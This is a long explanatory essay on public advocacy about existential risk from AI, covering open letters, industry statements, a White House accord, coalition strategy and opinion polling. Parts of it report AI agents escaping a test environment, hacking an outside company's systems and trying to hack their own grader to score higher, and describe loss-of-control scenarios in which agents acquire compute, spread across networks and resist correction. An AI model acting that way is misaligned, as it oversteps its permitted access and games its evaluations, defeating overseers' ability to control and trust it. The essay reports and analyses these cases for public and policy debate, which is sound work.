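# Informing the Public About Existential Risk from AI, and Building Coalitions with AI's Other Critics

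## The risk, the advocates and how the argument became public

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. For a long time, people worried about this risk mostly made their case privately to laboratories and officials. Since 2023 they have also appealed to the public through open letters, a book, resignations and public meetings. Some now seek allies among people who object to AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs, harm to children or the power of a few large companies.

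### The argument in brief

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing rules for their behaviour, and nobody yet knows how to reliably shape the goals that result. A system with the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, because people could switch it off before it achieved them, and a system far more capable than its makers might succeed. Competition between companies and between countries discourages anyone from slowing down while the problem remains unsolved. If all of this holds, people could permanently lose control of AI, and everyone could die.

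In this debate, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described one version, in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. He called this "entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

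A small real incident now supports the claim about goals. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. Nobody had told them to attack those targets, and they also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was slight. The incident is decent evidence that present systems can pursue a goal in ways their developers never intended. It is much weaker evidence about whether a later system could overpower humanity, and much of the expert disagreement is about how far the first implies the second.

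AI researchers disagree widely about the risk. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in late 2023, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%, and more than a third gave 10% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared computing's Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI. Hinton and Bengio have signed public warnings about extinction, while LeCun thinks the fear is badly overblown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He has a point, though it leaves open whether they will act to reduce the risk. In an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026),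 Amodei himself wrote that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all.

### Who is speaking, and four terms

AI safety advocates are people and groups who campaign mainly because of existential risk. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, is among the most active. Public-facing critics are a much larger and looser set of people who criticise AI in public, mostly for reasons other than extinction. They include journalists, scholars, unions, parents, clergy and politicians.

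Both kinds appeared on the programme of the "Pro-Human Assembly", which the institute organised for 15 September 2026 and which shares its theme with the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed speakers including Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic over safety fears; Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers; and Megan Garcia, who campaigns for laws to protect children online and whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot. The list also included the archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser in Donald Trump's White House. Some of the speakers don't fit neatly into either category. Sanders, for example, made his name attacking the power of the rich, and he also wants to outlaw superintelligence.

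Discussions of how to reach the public use the terms frame, concern, salience and mobilisation. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message emphasises and so encourages people to judge the issue by. Coxon emphasised survival when he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", while Garcia emphasises children, and a listener could agree with both and still want two quite different laws. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a particular risk, as when a voter tells a pollster that she is very worried about AI taking jobs. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think are important without being prompted. If the pollster asks the same voter to name the country's biggest problem, without giving her a list, she may not mention AI. It then has little salience for her, however worried she said she was. Mobilisation means getting people to act,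 for example by signing a petition, writing to their senator or voting differently. When Garcia told Curi that she hopes both parties will see AI as "a central issue going into the midterms", she was asking for salience, because people were already concerned.

### Four public appeals, 2023 to 2025

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signers asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. The letter combined several concerns, listing propaganda and the automation of jobs before the loss of control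 over civilisation. No leading company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that year.

Amodei still thinks the request was premature. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, so there was no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" That is a serious objection to a six-month pause in training, but it has less force against starting early to develop the means of slowing down. More than three years after the request, over a thousand AI company employees wrote that the world still lacked those means.

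The next appeal dropped the policy demand. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. None of the three had signed the pause letter. The statement was easier to sign because it committed nobody to anything, and advocates have since cited its signatories as proof that the fear is not a fringe one.

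*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where Yudkowsky has studied the risk from AI for more than two decades. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if any company or country builds it with anything like present methods. They therefore want an international agreement to halt its development everywhere, with monitoring of the computing power that large training runs need.

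A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Superintelligence Statement. The signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, but not other AI, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again, this time alongside Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, as well as Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Prince Harry and Meghan. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

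### 2026: the warnings come from inside

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signatories later reached 1,386. The employees wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that progress then accelerates beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The employees asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

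Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signers meant different things by it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Leo Gao of OpenAI went well beyond the letter's text: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

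The signers wanted the option to slow down later. As Stan pointed out on the day the letter appeared, they weren't asking anyone to slow down now. But within about two weeks, a column in Deseret News (2026) told readers that the employees' "very simple" request was to slow development until humans can be sure of controlling the models. The columnist also noted that at least a quarter of the signers had withheld their names. Other careful public demands will probably be simplified in the same way, since "build the tools to slow down, in case" is much harder to retell accurately than "slow down".

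Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, took his argument directly to the public on 8 September, when he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and added that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Huamani reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure probably refers to views, and X counts repeat views by the same person. It doesn't show how many viewers changed their minds, which pollsters would have to measure.

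The reply from inside the company set this resignation apart from earlier ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making a model's goals match what people intend), answered that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Sanders said the next day that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sceptics have long answered such warnings by saying that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", and the suspicion is more plausible for a chief executive with shares to sell than for an employee who is leaving.

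### The company leaders respond

The chief executives spoke on 12 September. In his essay Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. Within six to twelve months, he feared, a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

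- Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

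An hour later, Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and by evening Hassabis had said that the direction was correct but the details needed work. The whole sequence took nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

They had agreed to less than the headlines suggested. In his essay, Amodei rules out halting model training. Altman expects progress to stay rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be". The disaster Amodei put a date on was a ruined internet, which would be terrible but is not extinction. Advocates overreach when they cite these statements as support for a ban on superintelligence. But the statements are about as good as evidence of that sort gets for the claim that the people building AI think it is moving too fast to be safe.

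Other executives refused even that much. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said market forces suffice and "we don't need any new laws". They disagree with Amodei about the remedy, which does not show how likely either man thinks a disaster is. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for government. If they did not, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their own favour, or "an election-season psyop". The administration's standing objection was that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as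 one official told Axios. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing the manifestos of technology executives, made a different complaint. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked why the industry should be the one to police itself.

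### The White House accord and after

On 29 September Trump answered Karpf's question with self-policing. At the White House, he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to test whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to study the results. All of it is voluntary, though the text allows that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", as NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported. The companies were already doing some of what they promised.

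The published accounts of the accord mention no limit on how fast a company may advance, which is probably why Zuckerberg and Huang signed it alongside Amodei two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the danger would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself. Earlier the same day, Trump had promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI.

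*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) covered two other developments that day that help explain why outsiders doubt the companies' word. A New York Times investigation found that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a leaked share prospectus, Anthropic held out a valuation above $2 trillion and told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both companies have also shown signs of greater caution. The day before the signing, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

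In November Amodei followed up with an essay outlining legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great and that AI can be built safely. So the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down still opposes the pause that Sanders wants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found the essay's opening frustrating. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job more than he argues for it.

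## Deciding whether to go public, and what to ask for

AI safety advocates had sensible reasons for making their case privately at first. Few people were building advanced AI or writing rules for it, and they would read a long technical argument that no newspaper would print. Going public also risked turning AI into a party issue, as happened to climate change in the United States. Even Felix de Simone, an organiser at the protest group PauseAI US who wants a mass movement, told Transformer that campaigners must avoid making AI a partisan issue "at all costs" (*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, 2025). Many also feared that publicity would speed up the race to build superintelligence, because it is hard to explain why it is dangerous without explaining how powerful it would be.

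Advocates inside government used quiet persuasion to help shape Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute (which tests new models), and the transparency and testing rules in the European Union's AI Act. But Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its Act. Few voters had demanded these measures, so politicians probably risked little by undoing or weakening them.

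### Did a warning start the race?

People who argue that publicity feeds the AI race usually cite *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book took the extinction argument from a few specialist blogs to the bestseller list, and it "partially motivated OpenAI's founding", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI that December, and it released ChatGPT seven years later.

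So the fear was reasonable, but the story is a poor argument for privacy. The readers who responded by founding a laboratory were rich technologists, the sort of people advocates were also trying to persuade in private. Private persuasion has a similar record. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Google had also bought DeepMind months before Bostrom's book came out, so Altman would have had a rival to worry about even without the book. Most members of the public can't start an AI company, and the danger seems to come from convincing people who can build superintelligence that it is possible and valuable.

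AI companies hardly need more encouragement to race now. But warnings might still encourage governments to hurry, because an official could hear that superintelligence would be decisive in war and miss that nobody would be able to control it. Campaigners can reduce that risk by leading with the lack of control and saying less about the power.

### Leicht's objection and McCoy's reply

The most developed case against a popular campaign comes from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes a newsletter on AI politics. He thinks advocates have two assets, expert credibility and broad but vague public support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could spend both. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argues as follows:

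- Most people know little about AI safety, so they will judge all of it by its most visible members. Moderates can benefit from a radical wing if the public sees the two as separate, but here the same donors would often be paying for both.
- Politicians care about 5,000 callers because the callers suggest that many more voters feel the same way. If it turns out that a funded campaign organised the callers, politicians will discount them, and may discount people who would have called anyway.
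- Useful policy changes quickly and movements don't. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would be stuck with an unworkable demand today.
- Nobody can watch the risk of extinction fall. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and check their progress against the number of deaths, but AI safety advocates have no such number to keep a movement on course.

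The movement would then drift towards whatever its members felt most strongly about, and extinction might drop off its list of demands. Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow concerns, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. As evidence for the value of spontaneous support, he cites the Senate vote in July 2025, when 99 senators rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because the opposition looked genuine. Leicht doesn't object to citizens getting involved, but he later told a reader that he opposes "building and incubating this popular engagement strategically".

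Alex McCoy, a progressive organiser, called this outlook a kind of "anti-politics". He told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the law. If the AI safety community stays out of politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out". He also thinks argument alone can never match the industry's money, so advocates need allies who can bring voters.

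McCoy then took part in something close to a test of Leicht's prediction. In March 2026 he was leading the left wing of Humans First, a new group meant to organise ordinary people from both parties. The Center for AI Safety had set it up and lent it money. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* (2026), people who want AI built as fast as possible soon accused it of astroturfing, or presenting a funded campaign as a spontaneous one. The criticism seems to be a large part of why the group decided in April to become purely conservative, under the Trump supporter Amy Kremer. McCoy helped turn the left wing into a separate organisation before leaving. Kremer's group moved on to protesting against data centres, and the attacks continued.

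Leicht was right about the accusation and arguably about the drift. Whether anyone discounted genuine opposition as a result is much less clear. More than 30 people came to one of the group's July protests in New Jersey, in rain and wildfire smoke, and those whom Transformer interviewed had varied politics and mostly knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They had come to stop a local data centre. The charge of astroturfing circulated mainly on X and in private conversations in Washington. That is a small audience, though it includes the people Leicht was worried about. (Transformer's main funder has also given the Center for AI Safety more than $10 million, so the publication is not a distant observer.)

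Events have narrowed the disagreement. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a 2026 reply to another of his essays, argues that a movement against AI is coming whether he likes it or not, and that advocates should try to steer it. In the comments, Leicht agreed that the movement will happen either way, but he doubts that advocates can steer it precisely enough to get useful policy, and he fears they will damage their own position by trying. This version of his objection is better because it doesn't depend on keeping the public out. Its strength depends on how precise the policy has to be, which varies a great deal from one demand to another.

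### When public opinion changes policy

Polls showing support for AI regulation are weaker evidence of political power than they look. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the federal government made each change within four years. After accounting for what affluent Americans and organised interest groups wanted, they found that the preferences of middle-income Americans made almost no difference. Even changes that 80% of the public favoured happened only about 43% of the time.

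Middle-income Americans often got their way, since they and affluent Americans usually wanted the same things. The estimate of their separate influence rests heavily on the cases where the two groups disagreed, so quoting the result as proof that ordinary people never get their way, as many do, overstates it. Campaigners can still conclude from it that popularity is not enough, especially if they want to create a new rule, which is harder than blocking one.

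Policy seems to follow public opinion more closely on issues that get attention. Page had earlier studied American policy between 1935 and 1979 with Robert Shapiro, and they found that it tended to move with public opinion, above all when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. In American states, too, policy is more likely to match majority opinion on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018) found that states were more likely to match their immigration and health policies to opinion when the majority was lopsided. These are correlations, and issues that attract attention differ from obscure ones in other ways, so these findings don't prove that a campaign can change policy just by drawing attention to its issue. Most issues never attract attention. *Democracy's Denominator* examined hundreds of issues on the American national agenda from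 1947 to 2000 and found little or no relationship between public opinion and policy across the whole range.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper found that companies do best in what he calls quiet politics, where the subject is technical, few voters are watching and officials defer to industry's expertise. As he writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Similarly, American Affairs describes a study in which Mark Smith looked at more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side.

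This is awkward for Leicht, because keeping AI policy quiet means fighting where companies are strongest. He partly concedes this in *The Devil You Know* (2025), which explains that technology investors on the American right mostly win policies that few voters care about, and that AI was becoming too political for this to keep working. But his main argument survives, because he is worried about whether the resulting law is any good, and Culpepper's work is about who wins. *Seductive Salience* (2026) argues that once an issue is prominent, its fate depends on the price of groceries and the popularity of the president as much as on the merits of the policy. Public anger is then good at stopping things but bad at working out the details of a policy. Leicht would keep treaties and detailed safety rules away from public attention while officials work on them, and prepare good proposals in advance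 for issues, such as jobs, that will become prominent anyway.

Both men can be right, and Culpepper's later work suggests they are. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), he describes populism as noisy politics with little content, and notes that populist parties in power still make private deals with business. Publicity doesn't always hurt companies. Swiss business associations helped to defeat an inheritance tax in a referendum by arguing that it would kill small firms. But they were united, and companies that disagree among themselves are easier to beat. After the financial crisis, the British government could play large banks off against one another because each worried mainly about its own position. AI companies are now split over whether to slow down, which gives their critics a similar opportunity.

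Leicht says the complaint that this approach is undemocratic keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives may use their term to work out a solution, which voters can then judge. Most policy is made this way, but if advocates are right about the risk, voters might get their say only after the decision that mattered. Advocates may also not be able to work quietly for much longer. By July 2026, Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) was calling democratic accountability over AI a central issue of that year's elections.

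Timing also matters. Culpepper and Taeku Lee's book *Billionaire Backlash*, which Prospect reviewed, argues that corporate scandals turn vague discontent into outrage and make it embarrassing for politicians to side with lobbyists. Reformers then have a short time to pass laws that would normally fail. A group can use that time if it has a finished bill, but public sympathy alone probably isn't enough.

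Advocates can talk to officials in private without hiding the extinction argument from them. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them backed a campaign that names extinction and superintelligence openly. Other advocates had recommended sticking to current issues. Backing a campaign is a much smaller commitment for a lawmaker than voting for a law, but the result suggests that at least some of the old caution was unnecessary.

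### Three things a campaign might want

"Going public" can mean at least three things. A group might want people to understand the risk, whatever they decide to do about it. It might want a modest law, such as one requiring AI companies to disclose their safety plans, submit to outside audits and report serious incidents. Or it might want the public to consent to something drastic, such as an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

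People can support a modest law for different reasons. A parent wants to know when a chatbot has harmed a child, a union wants to know what a company is about to automate, and someone worried about extinction wants to know when a model has tried to escape its tests. A law with a broad duty to report incidents could serve all three without any of them having to accept the others' reasons. The companies also have less reason to resist a modest law, since they have already promised outside audits in the White House accord, and Amodei wants legislation on those audits. Passing such a law might therefore depend more on skilled drafting and lobbying than on public anger.

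Allies with different motives can still block a modest law when it involves a trade. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft bill that would have created federal rules modelled on the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Prominent AI safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, says in *The Flood* (2026) that the groups had committed themselves to an alliance with unions, child-safety groups and populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in return for narrow rules on frontier AI. The groups may have been right to expect a better deal later, but the alliance that had helped to defeat the moratorium made this bargain much harder for them to accept.

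A halt is harder, and the usual argument is that it is feasible only if people know the real reason for it. It would cost a great deal of money and delay real benefits. To work, it would have to last for years and cover rival countries and research that companies keep secret. Someone who mainly objects to data centres near their home has no reason to insist on any of this, and would be satisfied by a national ban on new data centres even if the same work moved abroad. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone wherever it is built will see why a national ban falls short. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* similarly argues that the political will for a pause will probably exist only where people broadly understand that AI could otherwise replace humanity.

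The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which Leicht himself has written about, is a good counterexample. It won a drastic change with voters who wanted it for many different reasons. But Britain could leave by its own decision, and it then spent years arguing about what leaving meant. A halt to superintelligence that began with that kind of argument would be in trouble, because the details determine whether it works at all. So people with mixed motives might well win a vote for something called a pause, but they are much less likely to get one that works and keep it in place.

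The data centre moratorium that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2026 shows how hard this is to judge in practice. Leicht expects such a coalition to produce a pause in only one country, which he thinks would be worse than no pause. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, published that March, agrees that extinction is a concern but warns that the bill would barely slow AI and would tie AI safety to weak environmental arguments. By contrast, *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* predicts that America's national security establishment would oppose a one-country pause, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht objects, with some justification, that this is an "incredibly specific prediction".

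The bill would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections, so it isn't quite as one-sided as its critics imply. The ban would put pressure on other countries, but it isn't an agreement with them, and a country that can make its own chips could carry on.

Leicht's plan is to start with transparency, add outside audits and then address any remaining danger with targeted measures. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* raises the obvious question of what happens if an audit finds that a system is too dangerous to build. A disclosure law can't settle that, but it can produce evidence that would lead more people to take the question seriously, which is a reason to support the law even if you think a halt is necessary. Advocates who think there are only a year or two left will find that too slow.

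### One budget, three plans

Suppose a group in the United States has $1 million to spend in a year. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the plan depends on the goal.

| | Public understanding | A modest state law | Consent to an international halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Adults who have never heard the argument | Legislators on the relevant committee, and voters in about a dozen districts | People willing to study the issue and organise others, plus national legislators and security officials |
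| Message | How developers train AI, and why nobody can yet be sure of controlling a much more capable system | Companies should report serious incidents and let independent auditors check their safety work | Nobody can safely build superintelligence yet, so every country has to stop, and stopping will be costly |
| Spending | $550,000 on videos, articles and talks; $200,000 on trying out explanations first; $250,000 on follow-up surveys | $350,000 on drafting and lobbying; $400,000 on organising voters; $150,000 on expert witnesses; $100,000 on checking enforcement | $400,000 on long explanations and volunteer training; $300,000 on briefings; $200,000 on working out how to verify a halt; $100,000 on surveys |
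| Measure of success | Months later, more people can explain the argument in their own words than in a similar group the campaign did not reach | The law passes with its audit and reporting duties intact, and a regulator has the money to enforce them | Supporters still want a halt after hearing the costs, and do not think a national ban would be enough |

A campaign for public understanding should count it as a success when someone can explain the argument for existential risk from AI and still rejects it. That person is little help to a group lobbying for a state law, which would rather have a parent who has never heard of superintelligence but will phone a senator about chatbots. The group could get its law passed without most of the state noticing. That would be a good result, but it would do almost nothing for public understanding.

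The group would learn very little just from a poll showing a large majority for the halt. It would also need to ask the same people whether they would settle for a ban on new data centres in the United States. Anyone who says yes may be a useful ally on other issues, but does not yet support an international halt. A million dollars won't produce a treaty in a year, so the sensible aim is to win over a smaller number of people who understand the demand well enough to reject a weak substitute. *Announcing Humans in Control* (2026) describes a grassroots group of roughly this type, which trains volunteers and wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

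American tax law also limits how a group can move money between these plans. Humans in Control has two legal arms for this reason. One pays for public education and training volunteers, and the other pays for work aimed at election candidates, which the first may not fund. A group that raises its whole million for education can't legally spend it on influencing an election if it later changes its mind.

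## What the public believes, and how to tell whether a campaign changed it

Most Americans and most Britons are uneasy about AI, and majorities in both countries think it is developing too fast. Far fewer people think of human extinction unless a pollster brings it up, and many who say they are worried about AI would rank several other problems above it. It is fairly easy to measure these views but much harder to find out whether a campaign changed them, and most campaign groups don't run surveys that could detect a change.

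### The latest polls

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys that asked Americans about AI in different ways. In all five, more people were negative than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Gallup also found only 9% positive. Many people choose a middle answer when offered one, which shrinks the positive share.

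Wording can make a large difference even within one survey. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), 35% of American adults said AI was generally a good thing, but only 18% thought it was having a positive impact on the world.

An AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026 found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing "too fast" (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In December 2025, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed about 2,800 British adults for *UK Compass*, and 65% said "too fast" while 2% said too slow. When asked to choose, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines, although 80% said they didn't trust the government to control AI.

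None of this shows that the public supports a halt. A teacher who wants fewer chatbots in schools and an activist who wants an international ban could both answer "too fast". When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans more directly, a majority said that developers should never build AI as capable as human experts, or should build it only after confirming that people can control it. An even larger share said the same about superhuman AI. But the institute campaigns against superintelligence, so its questions need careful reading. Half of its respondents thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developed "without proper safeguards", and their answer depends heavily on that condition.

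People also support regulation without fearing catastrophe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that respondents backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from future AI. The policies included compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and tighter export controls on chips. This helps anyone trying to pass a modest law, but it also means that a poll showing support for regulation is poor evidence that the public fears extinction.

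Whether polls show Americans becoming more negative about AI depends on the question asked. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so part of the rise probably came from people making up their minds. Pew asks how people feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% were more concerned than excited in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, and its latest figure is 52% again. Both results can be right, since someone who recently decided that AI will do more harm than good may already have been in Pew's "more concerned" group.

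### Extinction and loss of control

The clearest evidence on extinction comes from an older survey, *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024). Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to type in, without a list of options, three things they thought "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 9% of Britons would mention AI. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events with 25%.

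A year earlier YouGov had shown Britons a list of possible causes and let them choose up to three. About 17% chose AI. The surveys differ in other ways, but the list probably helped AI in particular, because a smaller share of people chose climate change from the list (38%) than named it without one. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it, or that they may think of it but worry about looking silly.

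Agreement is higher still when people only have to endorse a sentence. The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), which Deltapoll conducted for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, put the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement to about 1,100 people in each of nine countries. Between 40% (in Germany) and 56% (in South Korea) agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. But people can agree with that and still think extinction very unlikely. When Rethink Priorities, the research group where Elsey and Moss work, asked Americans for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the median answer was around 15% and the most common answer was around 1%. Campaigners who quote any of these numbers should include the question that was asked.

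Accounts conflict on how concern about loss of control has changed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that it has held steady, with around 60% of people concerned in various polls. They cite the nine-country survey of 2023 and a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where both lead authors work. But in 2026 advocates circulated a claim that Seismic had found concern falling from 67% to 36% in two years.

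Concern more likely held steady than halved. Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so a figure from two years earlier almost certainly comes from another group's survey, with its own question. Trippenbach and colleagues were also arguing that warnings about extinction had failed to move the public. A halving of concern would have been their best evidence, but they wrote only that concern was stagnating.

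A change of question could easily produce a gap that large. In the nine-country survey, more than half of respondents in nearly every country were worried about humans losing control of AI. But *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, found that only 34% of British respondents counted it among the top risks that AI poses to society. The supposed fall from 67% to 36% probably compares two questions like these, and nobody should repeat it without checking the wording of both. "Around 60%" is a fair description of how many people say they are concerned when asked directly, but it isn't a proper trend either, since it combines different countries and questions.

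### Why worried people don't put AI first

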